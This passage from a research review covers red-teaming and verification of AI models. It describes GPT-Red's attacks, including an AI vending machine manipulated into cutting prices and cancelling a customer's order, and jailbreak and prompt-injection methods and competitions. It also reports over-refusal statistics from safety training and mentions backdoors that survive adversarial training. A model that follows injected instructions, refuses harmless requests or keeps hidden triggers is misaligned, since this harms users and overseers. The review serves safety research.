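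### Training GPT-5.6 on the weaker attacks

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model. In scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, it found more successful attacks on GPT-5.1 than human competitors had. After practising on a simulation, it also got a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut a price to $0.50, order a product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

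OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. For one set of attacks, Wallace and colleagues measured how often each succeeded over repeated trials against a defender. They trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out all agentic coding tasks and one dataset from each type of task.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Stronger half of the attacks, and held-out datasets and tasks | Resisted from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the test |
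| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Attack success rate below 4% |
| Human attacks from the competition | Resisted all of them, after correction of one grading error |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

These results show that a model trained on weaker attacks can resist many stronger ones, but not that weaker attacks are better to train on. Wallace and colleagues split the attacks to create a hard test, and they report no run trained on the stronger half or on a random half of the same size.

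Stronger attacks expose the failures that the model most needs to fix, but an attack that nearly always succeeds is hard to learn from. The best attacks to train on may therefore get stronger as the model improves.

The results also lack a comparison with a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.1 had substantial robustness training without those attacks, but it differs from GPT-5.6 in many other ways. The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% is too large to dismiss, but some of it may come from those other differences. The attacks in that test also came from a trained attacker that specialized in this one trick, so the 95.9% figure measures how well GPT-5.6 handles a known type of attack.

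### Cycling and replay

CEGIS keeps every counterexample, so an old failure can't return. Reinforcement learning typically uses an attack for a few updates and then discards it, so a failure the model had stopped making can come back while training focuses on a different one. This problem is known as *cycling*.

Suppose tricks A and B each work 60% of the time. Training on one trick lowers its success rate to 5%, but raises the other's by 30 points because the model is no longer practising against it. Each round trains on whichever trick works better:

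| Round | Trains on | Success of A afterwards | Success of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5% | 90% |
| 2 | B | 35% | 5% |
| 3 | A | 5% | 35% |
| 4 | B | 35% | 5% |

From round 3 on, an attacker who knows both attacks can always succeed 35% of the time by using the one that the latest round didn't train on. Each round still appears to work, because the success rate of the attack it trains on falls from 35% to 5%.

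During GPT-Red's self-play, the attack success rate rose and fell repeatedly as the attacker found new strategies and the defender learned to resist them. Cycling, in which models lose old skills as they gain new ones, would produce a similar pattern, so Wallace and colleagues tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly all the defenders, including early ones, so they had not lost their skills. The defender's robustness to held-out attacks also rose almost steadily. Both results suggest that the rises and falls mostly reflected progress.

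*Replay*, which mixes old attacks into later training, is the obvious protection against cycling. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) argues that earlier loops neglected past failures, so it adds replay to a self-play loop by revisiting past attempts that earned a low reward. Zheng and colleagues used replay in some rounds of ReSI, with old safety examples making up 44% of the training data in the second round for one model and 20% in the third round for another. They did not repeat these rounds without replay, so its effect there is unknown.

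Replaying old attacks works only if the model can resist both tricks at once. If it can't, as in the simple task that Tramèr and Boneh constructed, replay ends the cycle, but both tricks still sometimes work. Replay also uses computation that could go to new attacks, and it uses more as the stock of old attacks grows.

### Over-refusal

*Over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, is a natural side effect of training on attacks because a model can avoid every harmful answer by refusing every request.

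Liu and colleagues prove that if an attacker and a defender with exactly opposite rewards reach a *Nash equilibrium* in self-play, where neither can gain by changing its behavior alone, the defender's reply to every prompt is safe. They assume that the defender always earns zero for a plain refusal and less than zero for an unsafe reply. The defender can guarantee zero by refusing everything, so it must earn at least zero at the equilibrium. If any prompt gave it less, the attacker would switch to that prompt, so none of its replies can be unsafe. But a defender that always refuses is also safe in this sense. The theorem also depends on the judge's definition of "safe", and it doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium.

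WildJailbreak includes harmless requests written to look like attacks, so it can measure both sides of the trade-off:

| Loop and model | Attack success, before → after | Harmless requests answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Microsoft, Qwen2.5-7B, smaller attacker | 85.9% → 31.7% | 99.2% → 95.6% |
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% → 8.5% | 100% → 94.4% |
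| Microsoft, Qwen2.5-7B, larger attacker | 85.9% → 21.2% | 99.2% → 88.8% |
| Self-RedTeam, Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% |
| AdvGame, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% → 6.4% | 98.8% → 69.9% |

The stronger attacker in Microsoft's study made the defender more robust, but for both base models, larger reductions in attack success came with more over-refusal.

The figures come from three groups with different grading methods, so changes within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. For example, in another test, XSTest, the original model answered 82.4% of the harmless requests by Paulus and colleagues' grading and 95.6% by Bullwinkel and colleagues' grading. Bullwinkel and colleagues report 95.6% for their own defender and 81.2% for AdvGame's, but they took the AdvGame figure from Paulus and colleagues. AdvGame therefore lowered the original model's score by about one point,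 and the rest of the gap between the two defenders probably comes from the grading.

The choice of harmless requests matters too. After training, AdvGame's Llama model answered far fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless requests but slightly more of XSTest's. WildJailbreak's harmless requests are written in the style of an attack, and the model had probably learned to refuse that style. XSTest's are innocent questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Linux process.

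The standard way to prevent over-refusal is to train on harmless requests as well. In Self-RedTeam, half of the starting requests are harmless, and the attacker can win by disguising one so that the defender refuses it. AdvGame also rewards the attacker for this, but it avoids giving the attacker and defender exactly opposite rewards, because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish. Tan and colleagues give the defender −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a safe and helpful reply. Their models kept most of their reasoning ability, but the tests did not include harmless requests that look harmful.

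Without such measures, training can make a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Liu and colleagues tested a rival training method, LLM-LAT, that stopped nearly all harmful replies from Llama-3.1-8B but reduced the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%.

ReSI rejects any update that lowers the share of harmless requests answered, or accuracy at following instructions, by more than three points. It compares each update with the original model, so small losses can't add up over many rounds. In the round with Qwen3.6-27B, the fine-tuned model failed this check because its instruction-following score had dropped from 98% to 92%. Reinforcement learning brought the score back to 96%, and the update passed. Across the whole loop, the share of XSTest's harmless requests answered rose by two to three points for two models and fell by 2.8 points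 for the other two. ReSI also used some of the final test's requests to select updates, so these figures may slightly overstate the models' performance.

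## Loops that end in a proof

Red-teaming loops stop after a set amount of training, and the finished model may still have failures that the attacker missed. To end with a guarantee, a loop needs a formal specification, a sound verifier and a final check that covers every input in the set. A specification is formal if a computer can decide whether any given output violates it. A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of something false.

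The guarantee comes entirely from the final check. Earlier counterexamples affect whether and how soon the loop reaches a model that passes, but the proof doesn't depend on them. If the final model passes, the result is just as certain even if the developer found the counterexamples with a crude falsifier or chose them badly.

### How a finite check covers infinitely many inputs

Some verifiers are logic solvers. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) explains that such a solver looks for an input that makes the negation of the specification true. If it returns "unsatisfiable", the domain contains no counterexample. It can reach that answer because it rules out whole intervals of inputs at a time.

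Other verifiers compute bounds. A leading one is α,β-CROWN, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) cover in their tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. It replaces each curved part of a function with straight lines that the function never crosses. Suppose the score x² − x + 0.3 must be zero or more for every x from 0 to 1. The curve x² never falls below the line x − 0.25, so the score is always at least 0.05, which proves that it meets the requirement.

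A cruder method, interval arithmetic, bounds each part separately. Here x² is at least 0 and −x is at least −1, so the score is at least −0.7, which neither proves nor disproves the specification. The verifier can then split the range into pieces and check each one. Interval arithmetic needs 20 equal pieces before all of them pass. α,β-CROWN also splits the domain when its bounds are too loose, and can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

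### Lyapunov functions

Control engineers often want to prove that a machine settles to rest. Its controller reads the machine's state, such as a pendulum's angle and speed, and calculates what force to apply. Simulations alone can't prove that the machine always settles, because they can test only finitely many starting states.

A *Lyapunov function* V covers every path the system can take at once. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) compares it to stored energy. V must be zero at the rest point, positive everywhere else, and falling along every path.

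For example, suppose a system has one state variable x, which changes at the rate x³ − x. Let V = x². Then V changes at the rate 2x(x³ − x) = −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative for every x between −1 and 1 except 0, so the system settles to 0 from every start in that range. At x = 2, V rises at a rate of 24, so x = 2 is a counterexample. No other V could remove it, because x keeps growing from there. The engineer has to change the controller or claim stability over a smaller region.

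There is no general method for finding V, so researchers train a neural network to serve as V. A counterexample is a state where V is not positive or does not fall. It refutes this V, but the controller may still meet the specification, and a different V might prove that it does.

A falling V also proves nothing about a path that leaves the region where the conditions hold. The usual solution is to pick a level c low enough that every state with V ≤ c lies inside the region. A path that starts in this set can't leave, because V would have to rise above c. This makes the set part of the system's *region of attraction*, the states from which it settles.

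### Hyperlyve

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, describe a CEGIS loop that trains V and runs a verifier in every round. V is a ReLU network, in which each neuron is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output that is linear in its inputs. The boundaries where neurons switch cut the state space into regions, and V is linear within each one. A round works like this:

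1. Hyperlyve lists all the regions, sharing the work among many processors.
2. It checks that V is positive at each region's corners, which is enough because V is linear there.
3. It checks that V falls throughout each region. The slope of V is constant there, so the verifier only has to bound the motion of the system, splitting the region where necessary.
4. It returns a counterexample for every region that fails. If V doesn't fall at some state, a local search moves from there to the worst violation nearby.
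5. The learner adds these states to the stored ones, mixes in fresh random states and retrains V. The loss includes a small penalty even for states that barely pass, which acts as a soft form of slack.

In one illustration, a network with eight neurons divides a square into 16 regions, ten of which fail. Another example uses the Lorenz system, three equations first used to study weather. In an early round on that system, Hyperlyve and two other verifiers each found a first counterexample in about 2 seconds, and Hyperlyve had returned 221 counterexamples within 12 seconds.

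Counterexamples become harder to find as V improves. Late in training a V for a two-jointed robot arm, only one region still failed. Hyperlyve found the failure in 13 seconds, α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes, and Vibecheck found nothing in an hour.

Yarbrough and colleagues also compared the whole loop with three other tools, including the two-stage method from *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025). The table gives the average time in seconds, with a limit of one hour. The epidemic models track infection in a network of towns or groups, with one variable for each.

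| System | Variables | Neurons in Hyperlyve's V | Fossil | LyZNet | Li and colleagues | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | 16 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz | 3 | 48 | Over an hour | 251 | 425 | 43 |
| Robot arm with a neural controller | 4 | 42 | Over an hour | Over an hour | No usable result | 3,194 |
| Epidemic | 3 | 24 | 2.6 | 150 | – | 7.0 |
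| Epidemic | 5 | 24 | 112 | – | – | 10.3 |
| Epidemic | 10 | 24 | Over an hour | – | – | 77 |

Fossil was faster on the smallest epidemic models, and Hyperlyve was faster on everything else. The tools train different kinds of network, so these times don't isolate the effect of the verifier. A separate test isolated it by having every verifier check the same finished networks. On the four epidemic models with seven to ten variables, Hyperlyve took just over 3 seconds each, while the other two verifiers timed out on all of them.

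It is less clear how much the choice of counterexamples contributes. Yarbrough and colleagues plausibly argue that failures from across the domain improve training, but they report no run with a single counterexample per round, or without the search for the local worst violation.

The ten-variable case was feasible because its V had few regions. Its 24 neurons have about 17 million possible on–off patterns, but only 107 of them occurred in the domain. The V for the Lorenz system had only three inputs but 10,868 regions.

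### Two gaps in the guarantee

Near the rest point, V and its rate of change both approach zero, so rounding errors make the check unreliable. Hyperlyve therefore leaves out a box that extends 0.000001 from the rest point in each direction. Yarbrough and colleagues report that Fossil leaves out a radius of about 0.0001, LyZNet 0.01, and the two-stage method 0.1 after rescaling. Strictly, such a check proves nothing about the region it leaves out. Hu and colleagues cover that region with a separate proof, which uses the fact that a smooth system behaves almost linearly close to its rest point.

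The other, larger gap is that a path can leave the box being checked. Yarbrough and colleagues treat the whole box as certified, and count its size as an advantage over tools that certify a region of attraction. In one of their test systems, x₁ changes at the rate x₁x₂ − x₁ and x₂ at the rate −x₂, and the box runs from −10 to 10 in both variables. From the corner where both equal 10, x₁ grows at a rate of 90, so the path leaves immediately. Other researchers proved in 2011 that this system settles from every start, but a check inside the box can show this only for starts whose paths stay inside, such as those in a set V ≤ c that fits in the box.

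### Why verification is hard

Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking V is *co-NP-complete*. In a co-NP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here that proof is the counterexample, a state at which anyone can evaluate V. As far as anyone knows, "yes" answers don't always have such a proof. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in co-NP, so a fast method that always worked would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem to take exponential time.

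Most of the difficulty in checking that V is positive comes from finding the regions. The check is quick once their corners are known, but Hyperlyve took almost 16 minutes just to list the 6.4 million regions of a network with eight inputs and two layers of 256 neurons.

### Training with a falsifier and verifying at the end

Failures are easier to find than to rule out, so many loops call the verifier only once. The two-stage method trains a controller and V together. The first stage trains V to resemble a function from a theorem by Zubov. This function is 0 at the rest point and rises to 1 exactly at the edge of the region of attraction. The values of V are then used to choose training states both inside and outside the current estimate of the region. Random sampling would rarely find states inside it. For a cart that balances a pole, the final region filled less than 1% of the training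 box.

The second stage is a counterexample loop that uses projected gradient descent to search for violations. The loop ends when the search has found none for a set number of steps, and α,β-CROWN then checks the result. On the cart, the full method always produced a proof. With the first stage alone, every simulated path settled, but the search still found violations and no run produced a proof. The counterexample loop alone also failed every time, because without a good starting point, violations accumulated faster than the learner could fix them.

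If the verifier still finds a counterexample after training, Li and colleagues narrow the claim instead of retraining. They certify only the states where V lies between a lower level c₁ and an upper level c₂, and move one of the levels to exclude the counterexample. Parts of the domain that have already passed remain verified, because the new claim is weaker. If V falls throughout the band between the levels and no path can leave through the sides of the training box, every path that starts below c₂ ends up below c₁ and stays there.

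For a drone with six state variables, α,β-CROWN took 58 hours to verify a band from 0.2 to 0.20001. Verifying even this thin band proves that paths starting below 0.2 never leave that set, but not that the drone settles. The cart took 21 hours. Systems with two variables took about 4 seconds, while dReal, an older logic solver, took between 2 minutes and 11 hours.

With 12 variables, longer attacks kept finding counterexamples even after prolonged training, so Li and colleagues had to rely on simulations of more than a million paths, all of which settled.

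The loop in *Neural-NPV Control* (Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues, 2026) also ends without a proof. It trains controllers for systems whose behavior changes over time, such as a drone in shifting wind, and existing verifiers don't directly support its condition on V. The loop stops when fewer than 1% of attacks succeed and the certified region has stopped growing. In a final test with a million attacked states, about 1% still violated the condition. All the simulated paths settled, but the simulations covered only one pattern of change per system. They are good evidence that the controllers work, but V doesn't prove it because some states are known to violate the condition.

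### Certified training

*Certified training* doesn't search for counterexamples. It trains the model to reduce an upper bound on the worst loss that any permitted change to an input can cause. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, put it next to adversarial training:

loss on the attacked input ≤ true worst loss ≤ computed upper bound

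Adversarial training reduces a lower bound on the model's worst loss over all permitted versions of an input, so the true worst loss may remain high. If an upper bound on that loss is low enough, the model provably classifies every permitted version correctly.

Developers usually compute the bound with interval arithmetic, one layer at a time. The bound is loose because it combines values that no single input can produce together, as in the example with x² and −x. The learner therefore gives up some accuracy to prevent errors that could never happen. Yet tighter bounds have given worse results in training. One explanation is that they make the loss jump as the weights change, which makes it harder to minimize.

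Adversarial training produces networks that are more accurate on ordinary inputs and often resist attacks well, but are hard to verify. The best recent methods therefore minimize a weighted average of the loss on attacked inputs and an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This average is no longer a bound on the worst case, so a low value proves nothing, and the proof again comes from a verifier that runs after training. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) explains that the standard measure, *certified accuracy*, is the share of test inputs for which a complete verifier proves the network robust.

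Melis and colleagues add a teacher network that has already had adversarial training. The new network learns to give the same output on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the original, while also reducing the interval bound. This raised certified accuracy by up to 5.4 points over a method that copies the teacher's internal features instead.

Certified training also works for Lyapunov functions. In 2025, Li and colleagues compared their two-stage method with two earlier ones on six systems with two variables. Shi and colleagues' method used certified training, and Yang and colleagues' method used counterexamples from gradient attacks. Certified training gave a larger region than Yang's method on four systems, but it succeeded less often on three of the six and equally often on the other three. The two-stage method beat both on every system, which suggests that the choice of training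 states mattered more than whether the learner used bounds or counterexamples.

### Why language models are out of reach

The V for the ten-variable epidemic has about 240 weights and biases. A language model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, is about 500,000 times as large as one of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. According to Li and colleagues' tutorial, α,β-CROWN can represent transformers, the type of network behind most language models. But its bounds loosen as a calculation gets longer and has more inputs, and splitting the domain soon becomes impractical.

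The input set is also enormous. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts. And most properties that developers care about lack a formal specification. "Never output this password" is formal, but "never help with a crime" depends on a grader's judgment.

### Proving an output instead of a model

A language model can still produce output that a computer can verify. In October 2026, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Anthropic's model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries (Anthropic, 2026). The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026). A computer can check each proof and reject faulty ones, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

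The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Fuzzing can only find counterexamples, but Claude turned some of its tests into proofs that cover all inputs up to a set size. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

These proofs guarantee properties of the libraries but not of Claude, which could write a correct proof and later insert a security flaw into another program. A proof about the model itself would have to cover every output it could give. Checking individual outputs is far easier, but it protects users only when each output has a formal specification and is checked before use.

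### When the specification or the environment is wrong

A proof covers only what its specification states. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the software proofs show that a program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. An image decoder could meet that specification and still return the wrong picture. The proofs apply only to 239 ways of calling the libraries, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't rule out a crash caused by a hardware fault, or one missed because of an error in that model.

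A mistake in setting up the problem can also invalidate a proof. Li and colleagues point out that two earlier methods for learning Lyapunov functions let the controller apply the wrong force at the target state. The machine would not stay at the target even if it started there, so the claimed guarantee of convergence was false.

Often nobody knows the exact equations of the system. Hu and colleagues estimate them from measurements, assuming that the true equations combine terms from a list the engineer supplies. The list may include unnecessary terms, but if it lacks a necessary one, such as a type of friction, the proof applies to a system that differs from the real one.

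In *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) allow for such errors by requiring a margin. They study systems such as lines of vehicles, where a small change in one vehicle's speed should not grow as it passes down the line. They train a network to predict how the vehicles move and measure its worst error on a grid of test states. Suppose that error and the grid spacing are both 0.01, and the real and predicted motion each change by at most 3 per unit of state, so the error changes by at most 6. No state is more than 0.005 from a grid point, so the error can grow by at most 0.03 between points, to 0.04. If V changes by at most 2 per unit of state, it has to meet its condition on the learned model with at least 0.08 to spare.

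This margin makes the proof hold for the real vehicles only if the limit of 3 is right for them. The verifier can compute the limit for the learned network, but for the real vehicles the engineer has to assume it from physics. If the true limit is higher, a margin of 0.08 may be too small.

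## What it shows when the search finds nothing more

Without a verifier, what a search shows when it finds no counterexample depends on how the inputs were chosen. If they were sampled at random, the result gives a statistical upper bound on the model's failure rate. An unsuccessful attack shows only that one attacker, with one method and one budget, found nothing.

### 3,000 tests without a failure

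Suppose a model fails on a share p of the inputs it receives in use, and a developer tests it on n inputs drawn independently from the same source. The chance that the model passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is just under 5%, and a higher p makes it lower. So if the model passes all 3,000 tests, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.1% of the time.

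If the failure rate could be as high as one in a thousand, a billion uses could include a million failures. After n tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n at 95% confidence, so lowering it to one in a billion takes about 3 billion such tests. Raising the confidence to 99.9% for the same limit takes only 2.3 times as many tests.

The limit also depends on the grader and on where the inputs come from. If the grader misses half of all failures, the limit doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. Kuhn and colleagues point out that in many practical settings nobody knows the exact distribution of inputs. If 1% of the inputs in use come from a source the developer never sampled, the model might fail on all of them, which would raise the original 0.1% limit to about 1.1%.

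### The scenario approach

The *scenario approach*, which Marco Campi and Simone Garatti developed for control engineering, uses the same random inputs both to train a model and to limit its failure rate. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes the basic method. The developer wants to minimize J(θ) while keeping the failure rate at or below ε. The learner draws N inputs independently at random and picks the θ that minimizes J among those that pass on all N. Campi and Garatti proved that, for convex problems, the chance of ending up with a failure rate above ε is at most

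Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to i = d − 1

Here d is the number of parameters, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs from N. The developer uses the smallest N that brings the sum down to an acceptable risk.

In the one-parameter model, where θ must be at least x, suppose all values of x from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The learner sets θ to the largest x in its sample, and the model fails on every x above that. Its failure rate exceeds ε only if all N samples fall below 1 − ε, which has probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. The formula gives the same answer for d = 1.

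The required sample grows quickly with the number of parameters. These are the sizes needed for 95% confidence in a failure rate below 0.1%:

| Parameters | Random training inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 |
| 10 | About 15,700 |
| 13,305 (as in one ACAS Xu network) | About 13.5 million |

The number of parameters, d, matters because the learner sees the inputs before it picks a model. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) explains that in a convex problem at most d of the inputs, called the *support constraints*, determine the solution. The learner would have chosen the same model without the other inputs, so they work much like a fresh test of that model.

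Convexity here means that J is convex and that if two parameter settings pass on an input, any mixture of them does too. Neural networks generally don't have this property, so the last row of the table is only an illustration. Without convexity, every input can be a support constraint. For example, a learner that memorized the right answer to each of its N inputs and failed on everything else would pass on the whole sample, but its failure rate could be close to 100%.

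Campi and Garatti later developed versions that count the support constraints after solving the problem, as the reference list of *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025) indicates. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) covers non-convex problems. But finding which inputs determine a neural network could mean retraining it many times.

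It is usually simpler to train the model by any method and then test it on new random inputs. The 3,000-test limit doesn't depend on convexity or the number of parameters, because the test inputs didn't influence the model. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) combines the two kinds of evidence for convex problems.

### Why the best training inputs can't certify a model

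Both limits assume independent random inputs, but a search for counterexamples chooses its inputs deliberately. On the one-parameter model, the search whose inputs slowly increased towards 1/2 leaves θ at 0.4997 after 3,000 rounds. The model then passes on all 3,000 stored counterexamples but fails on half of all inputs. Applying the scenario formula despite the broken assumption would put the failure rate below 0.1%.

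Random inputs, by contrast, may give the learner nothing to correct. If a model fails once in 10,000 uses, a set of 3,000 random inputs has a 74% chance of containing no failures. A developer therefore needs two sets of inputs, a searched set for training and a random set for measuring the result.

The random set also loses its value as a test once the developer trains the model on it. Suppose a model fails 5 of 3,000 random tests, and the developer trains the model on those inputs until it passes them all. A second run of the same tests will find no failures, even if the model has only memorized five answers.

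Drawing a new sample each time fixes this, but a developer who keeps testing until a sample shows no failures will eventually pass by luck. If the failure rate stays at 0.1%, each test of 3,000 inputs has about a 5% chance of finding no failures, and the chance that at least one of 20 such tests finds none is 64%. One solution is to allow a 2.5% chance of passing by luck on the first test, 1.25% on the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Each test then needs about 700 more inputs than the one before, and the tenth needs about 9,900.

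Attackers create a further problem because their inputs depend on the model. *Performative Scenario Optimization* studies decisions that change the distribution of the data. One of its results gives an upper bound on how often a new decision fails, but only for inputs drawn while the old decision was in use. Similarly, a sample of attacks on last month's model doesn't give a bound on how often an updated model fails once attackers have adjusted to it.

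### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A test that finds no failures is still informative, because some inputs come closer to failing than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to predict failures in samples much larger than the test.

A query that looks harmless in one trial may draw a harmful reply once in a thousand trials. Jones and colleagues call this rate the query's *elicitation probability*, p. They measure p for every query in a small test, take the ten highest values and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p). According to extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, these scores should fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. Extending the line gives a forecast for larger samples.

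On such a line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the worst query in 100 has a p of 0.03% and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 1.8%, then −ln p has halved, from 8 to 4. The forecast is then 14% for the worst query in 10,000 and 37% for the worst in 100,000.

They tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computation, they mostly measured p as the probability of one specific harmful answer. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten worst, was too low in 72%.

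The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method did better on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid shutdown. Its forecasts of the highest probability on these questions were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 on those where the small test had found no failure.

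These forecasts can help developers decide whether a model needs more work before release, but they don't replace a statistical limit. Jones and colleagues checked them on samples up to about a thousand times as large as the test, while a popular model may receive billions of queries. They also assumed that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test, and didn't study attackers who adapt.

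The method also needs some queries that come close to triggering the failure. If only one exact string makes an assistant leak passwords, the other queries may all have a p of zero, and no line fitted to them predicts the leak. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that adversarial training can leave deliberately planted behavior of this kind in place while hiding it from the tests used. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that their experiment doesn't show that models develop such behavior on their own.

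### Nine rounds of attack and defense in Go

A developer can also test a finished model by training a new attacker against it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues did this with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In 2023, Wang and colleagues had trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games, although amateurs could beat the attacker. The attacker exploited KataGo's errors in evaluating groups of stones that form a ring.

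Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo to beat the latest attacker and training the attacker to beat the new KataGo. After nine rounds, the final program beat all the attackers it had trained against. They then tested it against the last attacker from this process, which it hadn't trained against, and a separate attacker trained only against the final program. They also attacked a version that KataGo's developers had trained on hand-made examples of ring positions. In the table, "search" is the number of steps the defender's search takes before each move. 64 steps are enough for superhuman play.

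| Defended program | New attacker | Search | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on hand-made positions | Tricks the program into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Trained for nine rounds | Last attacker in the loop | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Trained for nine rounds | Separate attacker | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| Trained for nine rounds | Separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% | Under 5% |

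Each defender still beat the earlier attackers, so cycling doesn't explain these losses. Most of the successful new attacks varied the size or position of the ring, or the arrangement of stones inside it. People find all these variations about equally easy to handle, but the program had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule. Replaying old counterexamples gave little protection against similar new ones.

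More rounds might have helped. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that finding attacks faster would make it possible to train against many more. They also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, and a new attacker beat that version in 78% of games.

Later loops have had mixed results. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes eight generations of attack and defense on the software of a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot. By the fifth and sixth generations, attackers were targeting the new defense itself. The experiment was run only once per robot, so it can't show how often this happens.

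Language models trained in AdvGame, Meta's attacker-and-defender loop, did better against attackers they hadn't trained with. Paulus and colleagues tested their Qwen model against three established attack methods. PAIR and TAP revise a request in response to the model's replies, and GCG uses the model's gradients.

| Attack | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% |
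| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% |

This is a large improvement. The gain against GCG is smaller, which makes sense because the loop trained the model mainly on attacks in readable language. But all three attacks are general-purpose, and a determined attacker would design one for this particular model.

### New attacks on finished defenses

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against one model trained to resist prompt injection, a standard set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adapted attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so grading errors don't explain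 the result.

Fixed test sets are incomplete tests because they are small and easy to overfit, and real attackers have no reason to stick to them. Automated attacks are incomplete tests too. On a selected group of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants, taken together, succeeded every time.

These results show that a low success rate on old attacks is poor evidence of robustness. GPT-5.6's perfect record against human attacks from an earlier competition is evidence of this weaker kind, though GPT-Red's new attacks also rarely succeeded against it. The results don't show that training loops fail, because the three trained defenses in the study learned mainly from attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues note that in image classification, only training against attacks optimized inside the loop has given real robustness.

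*AutoDojo* (2026), an automated test for prompt-injection defenses, reruns its search against whatever defense is in use. If a developer retrains a detector on the attacks it found, it looks for attacks that the new detector misses. The strongest defenses it tested restrict where an assistant may get the details of an action, such as the address for an email, rather than trying to recognize malicious text. This limits the damage when the model is fooled.

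A large public competition gives a better idea of what people can find in recent models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the model take a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, keep the final reply from revealing it. 8,648 attempts succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

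For each model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. The rise would have slowed if participants had been running out of attacks, so they were still finding counterexamples for even the most robust model when the competition ended.

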